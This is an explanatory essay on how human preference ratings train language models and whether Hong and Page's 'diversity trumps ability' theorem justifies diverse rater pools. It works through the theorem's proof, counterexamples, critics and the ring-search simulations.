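# Does diversity trump ability among human raters? The Hong–Page result and preference learning

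## How human ratings train AI models, and the claim that diverse groups do better

Preference learning trains an AI model on people's judgements about which of its outputs is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it late in training. By then the model has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and usually to imitate example answers that people wrote, but its answers may still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. The people who judge its outputs are raters (also called annotators or labellers), and a dataset's rater pool is everyone whose judgements it includes.

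One well-known argument for a diverse pool of raters comes from research on problem solving, not rating. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, gave conditions under which a randomly drawn group of solvers outperforms a group of the best individual solvers. They summarized this as "diversity trumps ability". Whether the result should affect how a developer recruits raters depends on what the raters do and how the developer uses their judgements.

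### From one comparison to a trained model

The running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The recorded choice doesn't show whether the rater knew that Zuma had left office or just liked the more careful reply.

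Developers collect comparisons like this one because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Training a model with these comparisons is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides it into four steps: raters rank outputs, the developer aggregates the rankings if several raters judged the same output, the results are used to train a reward model, and the reward model guides the language model's training.

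Developers can combine ratings in different ways. Suppose five people had compared the two answers about South Africa and three had chosen GPT-4's. The developer could record a win for GPT-4, or could record that 60% preferred it. Under the first rule, a three-to-two split looks the same in the dataset as a unanimous vote. Keeping every rater's label preserves the split, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that a choice between two answers still hides differences between people, who may weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone differently without any of them being mistaken.

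Developers often build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it until it tends to give higher numbers to the answers raters chose than to the answers raters rejected. The reward model can then score outputs that no rater has seen, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a much longer course of training.

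To get from choices to numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the reward of answer A and r(B) for the reward of answer B. The probability that a rater chooses A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt. Training estimates the rewards from raters' choices. If raters choose A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the difference in reward that best fits their choices is about 1.

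The formula uses the same r for every rater. Liu and colleagues note that this treats all raters as if a single mechanism produced their preferences, when in practice they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Suppose, for example, that half the pool favours A by a difference of 2 and the other half favours B by the same amount. Each half chooses its favourite about 88% of the time, so the pooled choices split evenly and the fitted difference is zero, as it would be if every rater were indifferent.

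Researchers can partly fix this by multiplying the difference in rewards by each rater's reliability score. If the true difference is 1, a rater with a score of 2 chooses the better answer 88% of the time, and a rater with a score of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. This helps with careless or inexpert raters, but it does little for raters who want opposite things, because everyone still shares the same reward, r. Other researchers fit separate rewards to individuals or subgroups, but then somebody has to decide whose reward the model should follow. Liu and colleagues consider that choice, more than fitting a richer model, the central difficulty for statisticians.

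In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces higher-scoring outputs. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because training would otherwise drift toward outputs that score well only because of errors in the reward model. Direct methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, adjusts the language model itself to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Its derivation still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, so it also assumes one reward for all raters.

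### Human and AI ratings in 2026

AI models can also act as raters. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a human label costs roughly $1 to $10, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. People were the only reliable source of feedback until models about as capable as GPT-4 arrived, according to *Lecture 7* of Lambert's accompanying course. Lambert writes in the textbook that AI ratings have still not fully replaced human ones, and that the exact balance in the latest models is not publicly known.

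Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and AI-generated preference data at equal budgets. They trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on either preference data from people, at an estimated $1.30 per example, or data that AI models had both written and labelled, at one to two cents per example. For general helpfulness, most of the gain from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which it levelled off. Human data helped little at budgets up to $1,000, which pays for only 769 examples. At $13,000 it became competitive, and it beat the best AI-data result for two of the three models. For summarising Reddit posts, human data remained behind AI data at every budget tested.

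These comparisons are between whole datasets that differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labellers, and an AI model also did the final scoring. Banerjee and colleagues checked that model against two members of their team and found that it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other, though on only 50 comparisons per task. So I would not treat the dollar figures as a general measure of what human labels are worth relative to machine labels.

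The levelling-off is more relevant to the composition of a rater pool. A single AI judge voted 32 times on each pair, with the answers in shuffled order, and the majority vote decided the label, so every label still reflected one rater's opinion. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that extra examples may have stopped helping because the study relied on a single generator and a single judge. They did not vary the number of judges, so this remains a guess.

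### The Hong–Page claim and its appeal

Hong and Page claim that, under certain conditions on the solvers and the problem, a random group drawn from a large population of capable solvers will find better solutions than a group of the top individual performers. The top performers tend to be similar, so they get stuck on the same solutions, while members of a random group can often improve a solution that another member cannot.

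Hong and Page illustrate their claim with a hiring decision. An organisation with a hard problem tests 1,000 applicants, who score from 60% to 90%, so all are competent. It could hire 20 of the top scorers or draw 20 names at random. Hong and Page describe circumstances in which the random draw is the better choice, although most people would hire the top scorers.

This claim appeals to people who choose raters partly because it could prevent a dispute. A developer who cares only about the model's quality and a critic who cares about who gets heard would ordinarily expect to disagree about the rater pool. If diversity improves the answers anyway, they can agree on whom to recruit even if their reasons differ. The claim also has the authority of a theorem, and writers on AI cite it as one. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) cites Hong and Page as proving that cognitively diverse groups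 can be expected to outperform expert groups on sufficiently difficult problems. Hong and Page's own conclusion is narrower. They identify conditions under which this happens "in the limit", as the pool of candidates grows.

The case for diverse raters draws on the philosophy of science as well as on Hong and Page. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) start from the idea that people in different social positions notice different errors and hidden assumptions. They argue that varied feedback makes a model both more objective and more inclusive. They resist separating these benefits because they think values enter into most judgements about what to accept as true.

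Facts and values may be hard to separate, as they argue, but a developer still has to choose raters, and different aims favour different people. For a chatbot that answers questions about medication, pharmacists are an obvious choice if the aim is to find better answers. If the aim is to measure what patients want from such answers, the developer needs a sample of patients. And if patients are owed a fair say in how the chatbot treats them, asking them matters even where a good survey could have predicted their replies. Coyne draws a related distinction between the roles that raters may play.

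Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, object to the "business case" for diversity, which rests on improved performance, because it makes people from marginalised groups justify their presence by the gains they bring. Under that argument, an experiment that found no gain would count as a reason to leave them out.

### What kind of diversity

Hong and Page distinguish two kinds of diversity that people tend to conflate in everyday talk. Identity diversity is difference in demographic characteristics, cultural background and the like. Functional diversity is difference in how people represent a problem and try to solve it. Two raters of different ages and nationalities hardly differ in function if they both check an answer by looking up its factual claims. Two siblings may differ in function if one looks up the claims and the other checks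 whether the argument is coherent.

The 2004 result concerns only functional diversity. Hong and Page think it plausible that race, gender, age and geography shape how people approach problems, but their model does not include that link, and they warn that identity-diverse groups often have more conflict and less trust. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga specify that social and cultural diversity helps a group through this route to the extent that it brings variety in knowledge and skills relevant to the task. They add that highly regimented tasks give people little chance to use their different abilities. That seems a real concern for rating, where detailed instructions could leave a functionally diverse pool working in much the same way.

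They describe a second way diversity can help, in which people in mixed groups share more information and examine one another's claims more critically. This requires the members to interact. Raters who submit their choices separately, for a developer to combine later, don't interact, so they avoid the conflict Hong and Page warn about but also miss this benefit.

A diverse pool also differs from a representative one. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga imagine a population in which one ethnic group makes up 40% and three others make up 20% each. A pool with 25% from each group is maximally diverse in the sense of being balanced, while a representative pool would keep the 40/20/20/20 proportions. If the largest group and one of the smaller groups prefer answer A and the other two prefer B, A wins by 60 to 40 in the population. The balanced pool splits evenly, and a reward model that fits its choices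 will score the two answers equally.

The balanced pool is therefore a poor way to measure what the population wants. It may be better than a representative pool at catching mistakes that only members of a small group would notice, since a representative pool of 100 raters will contain only about two people from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also describe a third conception of diversity, supported by ideals of justice and inclusion, on which a pool is more diverse the further it departs from a historically dominant group.

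Writers do not always say which of these they mean. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends that the pool reflect "the diversity of the target population", and the methods it suggests, such as defining that population and recruiting to quotas, are ways to make the pool representative. Hong and Page's random group is different, because twenty people drawn at random from 1,000 applicants will tend to resemble the applicants, who may have little in common with the people who will use the model.

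The hardest part of comparing raters with Hong and Page's solvers is the problem they are given. In one of Hong and Page's examples, the design of a petrol engine, every solver is trying to raise efficiency, and a design's efficiency doesn't depend on who is searching. A reward model has no such quantity to start from, because developers construct its scores from the raters' choices. Applying the result to a rater pool therefore requires first finding out whether raters are random draws from a common set of problem-solving methods, and whether they are all solving the same problem.

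## The proof: what Hong and Page assume and what follows

Short accounts of the diversity-trumps-ability result tend to omit its conditions. For example, Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, introduces it as the finding that the more diverse of two similarly sized groups generally outperforms the more competent one.

### The model and its conditions

The model starts with a finite set X of possible solutions. A value function V gives each solution a score between 0 and 1, and exactly one solution, x*, scores 1. All solvers use the same V, so they never disagree about which of two solutions is better.

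A solver starts from some solution, searches for improvements and eventually stops. Hong and Page's theorem uses only the endpoint of this search, written φ(x) for a solver φ that starts from x. If φ(x) = x, the solver is stuck at x. Two people who stop at the same solution from every start count as the same kind of solver, even if they search differently. The starting point is drawn from the same probability distribution for all solvers, and every solution has some chance of being drawn. A solver's ability is the average of V(φ(x)) over this distribution.

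Write Φ for the set of all kinds of solver. The conditions are:

- No solver makes a solution worse: V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x. A solver who starts at x* therefore stays there.
- A solver who has stopped gains nothing by searching again: φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- Difficulty: no solver always succeeds. For every φ there is some x with φ(x) ≠ x*.
- Diversity: from every solution except x*, some solver can find a better one. For every x ≠ x* there is some φ with V(φ(x)) > V(x).
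- Uniqueness: one kind of solver, φ*, has higher ability than all the others.
- A group stops only at a solution where every member is stuck.
- Random draw: each member of a group is picked independently from one fixed distribution μ over Φ, and μ has full support, meaning that μ(φ) > 0 for every φ.

The diversity condition above is slightly stronger than the one printed in the paper, for a reason critics later pointed out. The condition on groups does not specify how members cooperate. For example, they could work as a relay, in which one solver searches until stuck and the next takes over from there.

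Hong and Page's Theorem 1 compares two groups of N1 solvers. The first group is drawn at random, one solver after another. The second consists of the N1 solvers with the highest ability in a separate pool of N, drawn from the same distribution. With probability one, there are sizes N1 and N, with N larger than N1, at which the first group outperforms the second.

### An example with four solutions

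*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has four solutions and three kinds of solver, and the best solution is d.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

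If all four starts are equally likely, solver 1 averages (1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4. Solvers 2 and 3 both average 11/16, so solver 1 is uniquely best. No solver always reaches d, and from each of a, b and c at least one solver can improve, so the example meets the conditions.

When solvers 1 and 2 work together from a, solver 1 moves to b and gets stuck. Solver 2 then moves to c, and solver 1 moves from there to d. Both are stuck only at d, so this pair succeeds from every starting point. The possible groups perform as follows.

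| Kinds of solver in the group | Where it can get stuck short of d | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | b | 3/4 |
| 2 only | a, c | 11/16 |
| 3 only | b, c | 11/16 |
| 1 and 3 | b | 3/4 |
| 2 and 3 | c | 13/16 |
| 1 and 2, with or without 3 | nowhere | 1 |

Solvers 1 and 3 work differently, since only one of them can improve c, but solver 3 adds nothing to solver 1. Solver 2 has the same ability as solver 3 but adds a great deal, because it can move from b, where solver 1 is stuck. A solver who works differently therefore helps a group only if it can continue from a point where the others would stop.

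Suppose each draw is equally likely to produce any of the three kinds. A random group beats a group of copies of solver 1 if it contains solver 2 and at least one solver of another kind. A group of n contains no solver 2 with probability (2/3)^n and nothing but solver 2 with probability (1/3)^n. It therefore wins with probability

1 − (2/3)^n − (1/3)^n,

which is 44% for a group of two, 86% for five and 98% for ten. Even a random pair, which wins less than half the time, does better on average than two copies of solver 1 (about 0.81 against 0.75), because many of the other pairs tie and the losses are small.

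In this example, solvers 2 and 3 together average 13/16 and solver 1 averages 12/16, so a random group without solver 1 can outperform it on average. Romaniega's remark that such a group can't outperform solver 1 is correct only if outperforming means reaching d from a start where solver 1 fails, which is how Romaniega defines it in one simplified version of the theorem. Solvers 2 and 3 do better than solver 1 from a and b because they reach c, but they never get from c to d.

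Critics often say the random group succeeds because it contains the best solver plus some helpers. That explanation only partly fits the example, where half of the winning pairs don't include solver 1. It fits larger groups much better. With ten members, the chance of winning without solver 1 is under 2%.

### The two halves of the proof

The first half of the proof concerns the random group. Take any solution x other than x*. By the diversity condition, at least one kind of solver can improve on x, and full support means that this kind has some chance of being drawn. Let m be the smallest chance that any kind has. Then a single draw produces a solver who is stuck at x with probability at most 1 − m. The draws are independent, so the probability that all n members are stuck at x is at most

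(1 − m)^n.

As n grows, this shrinks towards zero. The chance that the group can get stuck short of the best solution is at most the sum over all solutions other than x*, which is (|X| − 1)(1 − m)^n, where |X| is the number of solutions. The group's expected performance therefore approaches 1. Hong and Page use the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, to extend this to whole sequences of draws. With probability one, a group that keeps adding random members comes arbitrarily close to perfect performance.

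In the four-solution example, m is 1/3. Only solver 2 can move from b, so the chance that nobody in the group can do so is exactly the bound, (2/3)^n.

The second half of the proof concerns the group of the best. By the law of large numbers, the share of φ* in the pool approaches μ(φ*) as the pool grows, so a big enough pool contains at least N1 copies of φ*. No other kind has equal ability, so the top N1 are all copies of φ*. Copies get stuck in the same places, so a group of them performs exactly as well as one copy. By the difficulty condition, that performance is less than 1.

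The last step is to choose N1 large enough for the random group to exceed the ability of φ*, and then N large enough to fill the group of best performers with copies of φ*. With N1 = 10 in the example, a pool of 60 contains 20 copies of solver 1 on average and has about a 99.9% chance of containing at least ten. The best ten then score 3/4 together, and ten random solvers beat them 98% of the time.

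A smaller pool makes the group of the best more varied. In a pool of 20, there is about a 91% chance that solver 1 appears fewer than ten times, so other kinds of solver fill the remaining places in the group. If one of them is solver 2 and at least one copy of solver 1 is present, the group always reaches d. Romaniega finds it paradoxical that someone choosing the best solvers would prefer a smaller pool. This happens because solvers are picked by their individual scores, without checking whether they duplicate one another.

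The theorem's wording, "with probability one, there are sizes", puts the probability first, so the group sizes may depend on how the draws come out. The theorem therefore doesn't give a fixed size that always works. Romaniega compares this to a stopping rule under which the selector keeps drawing until the needed solvers have turned up, which in effect removes the randomness that the draw was supposed to introduce.

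That is a fair description of the theorem as stated, but the first half of the proof also gives a result for groups of fixed size. In the example, 3 × (2/3)^n falls below 5% at n = 11, so a group of 11 chosen in advance reaches d with at least 95% probability. For a problem with 1,000 solutions in which the rarest kind of solver has a 1% chance of being drawn, the same calculation gives a group of 986. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula assumes the worst about every solution. The required size grows slowly with the number of solutions and depends much more on how rare the needed solvers are.

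### What happens when the draw changes

The example fails without full support. Suppose the recruiter never finds anyone like solver 2. Solvers 1 and 3 both get stuck at b, so no group exceeds 3/4, whatever its size. Solver 2 may still exist, but the theorem concerns the distribution from which the recruiter draws.

A selection rule that looks sensible can cause this. If the recruiter tests everyone individually and sets a pass mark of 0.7, solvers 2 and 3 fail because they each score 0.6875, and only copies of solver 1 remain.

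If solver 2 has a 1% chance on each draw, full support holds and the theorem applies. But ten draws include solver 2 less than 10% of the time, and 50 draws about 39% of the time. It takes 299 draws to include solver 2 with 95% probability. Any positive chance is enough for a result about the limit, but it gives little assurance about a group of ordinary size.

It also matters that recruits are drawn independently. Suppose they arrive in pairs, because everyone brings a friend who works the same way. A group of ten then contains only five independent draws. If the three kinds of solver are equally likely, the group's probability of beating copies of solver 1 drops from 98% to 86%.

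The distribution μ need not be uniform or match the composition of any population. The theorem holds even if μ heavily favours one kind of solver, as long as every other kind has some chance of being drawn. A random draw in Hong and Page's sense therefore need not produce a representative group, and a small sample may not be varied. Three draws from three equally likely kinds give one of each only 22% of the time.

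### Ties and the missing condition

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem as printed is false. Hong and Page had written the diversity condition as φ(x) ≠ x, which requires only that some solver moves away from x. They took this to mean that some solver can improve on x. The two conditions are equivalent if all solutions have different values, but Hong and Page had not assumed that.

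Thompson's counterexample uses four solutions, a, b, c and d, with d the best and b and c tied for second. Solver 1 can get from a to d but is stuck at b and c. Solver 2 moves from b to c, and solver 3 moves from c to b. Some solver can always move, as the printed condition requires, but solvers 2 and 3 only move the search between b and c, so no group does better than solver 1 alone.

Thompson repaired the theorem by also assuming that V is one-to-one, so that different solutions always have different values. Assuming directly that some solver finds a strictly better solution also works.

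Page replied in a 2015 letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, which had published Thompson's article. He wrote that the counterexample violates a condition in his book *The Difference*, which he described as requiring that some solvers can always find a solution of higher value. Romaniega objects that the book words the condition differently, requiring that any solution short of the best fail to be a local optimum for some of the solvers.

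The 2004 paper uses "local optimum" in two ways, and whether those two wordings are equivalent depends on which one applies. When Hong and Page introduce the model in prose, a solution is a local optimum for a solver who considers no solution of higher value. Page is right under this definition, because b is a local optimum for all three of Thompson's solvers and the example therefore breaks the condition. In the section containing the theorem, however, a solver's local optima are the points where her search stops. Solver 2 never stops at b, so the example satisfies the condition and Thompson is right. The counterexample therefore refutes the theorem as printed, although the paper already contained the idea needed to repair it.

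Romaniega also quotes a 2017 reply to Thompson by Daniel Kuehn, who argued that a simple tie-breaking rule would solve the problem. Kuehn pointed out that shoppers who are indifferent between an apple and an orange still make it to the cashier. Romaniega correctly answers that a rule for choosing between b and c never takes anyone to d. Kuehn's rule does save the theorem, because it excludes Thompson's three solvers. If the rule ranks c above b, solver 3's move from c to b makes the solution worse, which the model forbids. But the rule would not help a group of real people who were stuck in the same way.

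Ties between solvers are a separate problem. Hong and Page wrote that if V is one-to-one and all starts are equally likely, there must be a uniquely best solver. Romaniega shows that this is false. Suppose four solutions are worth 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, values that fit Romaniega's construction. One solver stays put if it starts at the first or second solution, but can get from the third to the fourth. The other can get from the first or second to the third, but no further. Both average 0.625. Together they always reach the fourth solution, so if both count as the best, a group of the best solvers can be perfect and no random group can beat it.

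The mistake doesn't damage the proof, because the proof assumes a unique best solver, and exact ties like this one are rare. But the case shows that the comparison can depend on a difference in ability of less than one percentage point. If the third value were 0.51 instead of 0.5, the second solver would be uniquely best, with 0.6325. In a large enough pool, the top solvers would then all be copies of that one, and together they would score 0.6325 when they could have scored 1. An employer who measured ability with any error would probably select both kinds of solver.

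### Copies of solvers

The second half of the proof needs a pool with many identical solvers. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws form the random group, which will almost certainly contain all six solvers. The best 50 results from another 10,000 throws form the group of top performers, which will almost certainly be 50 copies of the best solver. In this example, the theorem compares a group containing all six solvers with a group containing only the best one.

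Thompson argues that nobody picks 50 workers from six applicants, and that an employer using the theorem would need to clone the applicants and hire tens of thousands of workers. A defender can answer that the copies can be different people who use the same method. If 1,000 applicants use six methods among them, many applicants share each method, and the top 20 scorers might well all use the best one. The required group size also depends on the number of kinds of solver. For a case with 12 kinds, Romaniega estimates that it takes about 17 draws on average to collect two particular kinds that together can beat the best solver, and about 36 to collect all 12.

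Hong and Page's example of hiring 20 people from 1,000 applicants shows the limits of this answer. For the top 20 to be all of one kind, that kind has to make up at least 2% of the applicants, and its members have to stop at the same solution from every start. If each applicant works in a slightly different way, the top 20 are 20 different solvers and the second half of the proof no longer applies. The first half doesn't show that 20 random draws are enough to beat the best solver, either. With 1,000 equally likely kinds, it takes nearly 7,500 draws on average to collect them all, though a much smaller group may be enough.

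In the four-solution example, the random pair won on average when copies of each solver were available, but choosing by ability does slightly better without copies. Suppose there is only one solver of each kind and the group has two places. The best two are solver 1 and either solver 2 or solver 3, who are tied. If a coin toss decides between them, this pair averages 0.875, while a random pair of different solvers averages about 0.854.

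Romaniega also considers it arbitrary to draw the random group separately, when an employer would pick both groups from the same applicants. This objection seems weaker, because a random subset of independent draws is itself a set of independent draws. Taking both groups from one pool therefore doesn't change the random group's chances at any given size. The random group is no longer certain to win because its size is fixed in advance, and that would be true with separate draws too.

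Hong and Page assume that copies of a problem solver add nothing. Romaniega illustrates this with a magic wand that could create 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao to work on a hard problem. Under Hong and Page's conditions the wand would be useless, because every copy would get stuck where the first one did. But real people with the same training could divide up the work, or make further progress given more time. If copies can do that, a large group of the best may also approach the best solution, and the random group is no longer guaranteed to win. How much this matters depends on the task. Ten equally skilled people searching a library for a document can take different shelves, but dividing the work won't help ten people who believe the same false rumour, because they will all accept the same false answer.

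Hong and Page say that identical top performers are an artefact of the simple version with finitely many solutions, and that in a more general version, in a working paper, the best solvers are similar but not identical. Romaniega replies that the general version also assumes this similarity, because one of its conditions places the best solvers close to the single best one. The critics seem to be right on this point. Hong and Page write that the best performers "necessarily become similar" as the pool grows, but this follows from the assumption that one kind of solver is uniquely best and the pool contains many copies of it. The proof does not show that high scorers in general tend to think alike.

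### Is the theorem trivial?

Thompson's broadest charge is that the corrected theorem does little more than restate its hypotheses. Romaniega makes this explicit with a version without probability. All the solvers working together always reach x*, because any other solution can be improved by at least one of them and there are only finitely many solutions. The best solver alone sometimes fails, by the difficulty condition, so the whole set outperforms the best solver. In Romaniega's view, this argument already contains everything about diversity and ability, and the random draws only ensure that the right solvers end up in each group.

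One answer is that the premises of any valid theorem contain its conclusion, so all of mathematics is trivial by this standard. That is true, but it doesn't distinguish obvious theorems from surprising ones. Romaniega considers and rejects a comparison with the Condorcet jury theorem, an older result about majority votes. It is hard to guess from that theorem's premises how reliable a large majority becomes without doing the mathematics, whereas Hong and Page's conclusion is fairly plain once someone has listed their premises.

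Romaniega has the stronger argument about the bare conclusion. Few people would guess from the formula (1 − m)^n that a 1% chance calls for 299 draws, but Hong and Page use the formula only on the way to a limit. Although the conclusion follows obviously from its conditions, it is still true wherever they hold. Its triviality is a good reason not to cite the theorem as evidence that diverse groups do better, but leaves open how often real groups and problems meet the conditions.

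A more damaging argument starts from Romaniega's point that, under these conditions, a large enough random group not only beats the best solver but finds the best solution from every start. Its members also all agree on that solution, since nobody who reaches x* leaves. Large groups of capable people often fail to find the best solution, and often end up divided. When that happens and the group wasn't simply too small, at least one of the conditions must be false. Perhaps nobody could improve on the solution where the group stopped, or members disagreed about what would count as an improvement.

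Some popular versions of the theorem obscure this problem by describing its conditions too generously. Romaniega quotes a 2007 article in which Page requires that each solver's local optima "can be written down in a list", which Page takes to mean that the solvers are smart. But a solver who goes to the worst possible solution from every starting point also meets this requirement, because the list then has one entry. The much stronger condition that no solver ever makes a solution worse would exclude such a solver, but the article doesn't include it.

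Romaniega then relaxes this condition to prove a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity". If one member changes the solution and the next changes it straight back, the group stops in disagreement. In the "ability" group, nobody makes a solution worse, and all the members know the way to x* from certain starting points. From any other point, exactly one member can make progress. In the "diversity" group, many members can make progress from almost every point, but one member makes the solution worse from one point. The ability group always reaches x*, while the diversity group sometimes stops in disagreement, so its average is below 1.

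The names of the two groups are misleading here as well. The ability group contains someone who can improve every solution short of x*, so it satisfies what Hong and Page call diversity. Romaniega's definition of the diversity group doesn't guarantee this at the point where the harmful move occurs. The result therefore doesn't contradict Hong and Page's, and the proof doesn't show how far the diversity group falls short. Romaniega claims no social significance for the result and offers it to show how much the choice of assumptions determines the winner. It does show that, and it also identifies a real risk in recruiting for variety alone, because some people who see things differently may undo good work.

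Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, concedes that the theorem doesn't literally apply in realistic cases but argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss it. Barrett draws from it a mechanism called "baton-passing", which can work in more settings than the theorem covers, including bargaining between people who don't share values. In the four-solution example, solver 1 gets stuck at b and solver 2 carries on to c. The mechanism only requires that one person can continue from where another has stopped, not that there is a uniquely best solver or a pool with many copies of each solver. It doesn't guarantee that a random group will beat a group of the best solvers.

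### Why two options are too few

Raters usually choose between two answers, and the theorem can't apply to such choices. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that no set of solvers can satisfy all the theorem's assumptions when there are only two options.

With only two options, x and the best option x*, the diversity and difficulty conditions conflict. Every solver who starts at x* stays there, and the diversity condition requires that some solver can get from x to x*. That solver reaches x* from both starts and so always succeeds, which the difficulty condition forbids. With three options, both conditions can hold. One solver might be able to reach the best option from the worst but not the middle one, and another from the middle one but not the worst, so neither always succeeds alone but together they do.

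A developer could try to get around this by treating a batch of comparisons as one problem. Ten comparisons with two possible labels each give 1,024 possible sets of labels, and a group might be able to improve such a set step by step. But each rater would need to see the earlier raters' labels and correct only the wrong ones, and everyone would have to recognise a correction as an improvement. Raters who label the same ten pairs separately don't see each other's labels, so they can't build on each other's corrections.

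## Computer simulations: when random groups beat the best performers

The theorem may need very large groups, and its best performers are identical. Hong and Page's 2004 paper also reports a computer simulation with groups of 10 and 20, in which the best performers all have different heuristics. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues regard this simulation, rather than the theorem, as the main support for the claim that diversity trumps ability.

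### A search on the ring

The solvers look for high values on a ring of 2,000 points. The computer gives each point a random value between 0 and 100, so the values of neighbouring points are unrelated. Each solver has a heuristic, which is an ordered list of three different whole numbers from 1 to 12. Each number is how many points ahead the solver checks for a higher value. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such lists, with one solver for each.

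Hong and Page illustrate the search with a smaller ring of 200 points. A solver with the heuristic (1, 4, 11) starts at point 194. With some invented values, its search might go like this:

| Position | Step | Point checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 (value 62) | 1 | 195 (value 40) | stays |
| 194 (value 62) | 4 | 198 (value 75) | moves to 198 |
| 198 (value 75) | 11 | 9 (value 88) | moves to 9 |
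| 9 (value 88) | 1 | 10 (value 31) | stays |
| 9 (value 88) | 4 | 13 (value 54) | stays |
| 9 (value 88) | 11 | 20 (value 70) | stays and stops |

The third check wraps around to point 9, since 198 + 11 is 209 and the ring has 200 points. After three failed checks in a row, the solver is stuck.

In a group, the next solver takes over at point 9. If its heuristic is (2, 5, 7) and point 14 has a value of 93, it can move there. The solvers keep taking turns until none of them can find a higher value. The score of a solver or a group is the average value of the points where it stops, across all possible starting points.

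Hong and Page ranked the solvers by individual score, then compared a group of the best with a group drawn at random. They also tried longer steps, up to 20, which allow 6,840 different solvers. The groups' average scores over 50 trials were as follows.

| Group size | Longest step | Best performers | Random group | Random group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 0.94 |
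| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 2.56 |

They found similar patterns with rings of 200 to 10,000 points and heuristics of two to seven numbers.

The solvers differed very little in ability. In one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best of the 1,320 scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 individually, only 1.5 points more than the ten random solvers, who averaged 85.6. Working together, the random ten reached 94.7 and the ten best reached 93.2. Choosing at random could lower average ability much more for an employer whose applicants scored anywhere from 60% to 90%, as in Hong and Page's hiring example.

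### Why the random group wins

A group gets stuck at a point when none of its members' steps leads to a higher point. The points where it can get stuck therefore depend only on which steps its members have between them, not on how many members share a step or the order in which members use their steps.

The highest of n random values between 0 and 100 averages 100n/(n + 1). A point that is higher than the points at three given distances from it is the highest of four, so it averages 80. With six distances the average is 87.5, and with twelve it is about 93. Actual scores are somewhat higher because more searches end at the higher points, but each additional distance still raises the average by less than the one before.

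The best performers share many of their steps. Grim and colleagues list the nine best solvers on each of ten random rings. On the first ring, all nine have steps 4 and 12, and together they have only five different steps. Nine solvers drawn at random would have, on average, about 11 of the 12 possible steps.

A group of ten random solvers has all 12 steps about 46% of the time, lacks exactly one about 41% of the time, and lacks two or more about 13% of the time. Because the random group already had nearly every step, doubling it to 20 added only 0.19 to its score, while doubling the group of best performers added 1.22.

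The theorem does not explain these results, although Hong and Page present it as the logic behind them. Thompson points out that the simulation usually breaks the theorem's condition that some solver can always find an improvement. From the second-highest point on the ring, the only improvement is the highest point. If the longest step is 20, a solver can reach it only if it is among the next 20 points, and the chance of that is about 1%. Otherwise, even all 6,840 solvers working together would get stuck. In the simulation, random groups get stuck less often than groups of the best solvers, but neither kind of group can reliably find the highest point.

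### Randomness or coverage?

Hong and Page attributed the random groups' success to diversity, which they measured by comparing heuristics position by position. The heuristics (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6), for example, count as completely different because they differ in all three positions, even though they contain the same numbers. With ten solvers per group and steps up to 12, diversity averaged 91% in the random groups and 71% in the groups of best performers.

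Thompson reasoned that if diversity caused the random groups' success, groups with the highest possible diversity should do even better. She reran the simulation with several such groups, and every one scored below the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm, such as a test for whether a number is prime. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Daniel Kuehn dismissed most of Thompson's criticisms but thought her point about randomness valuable.

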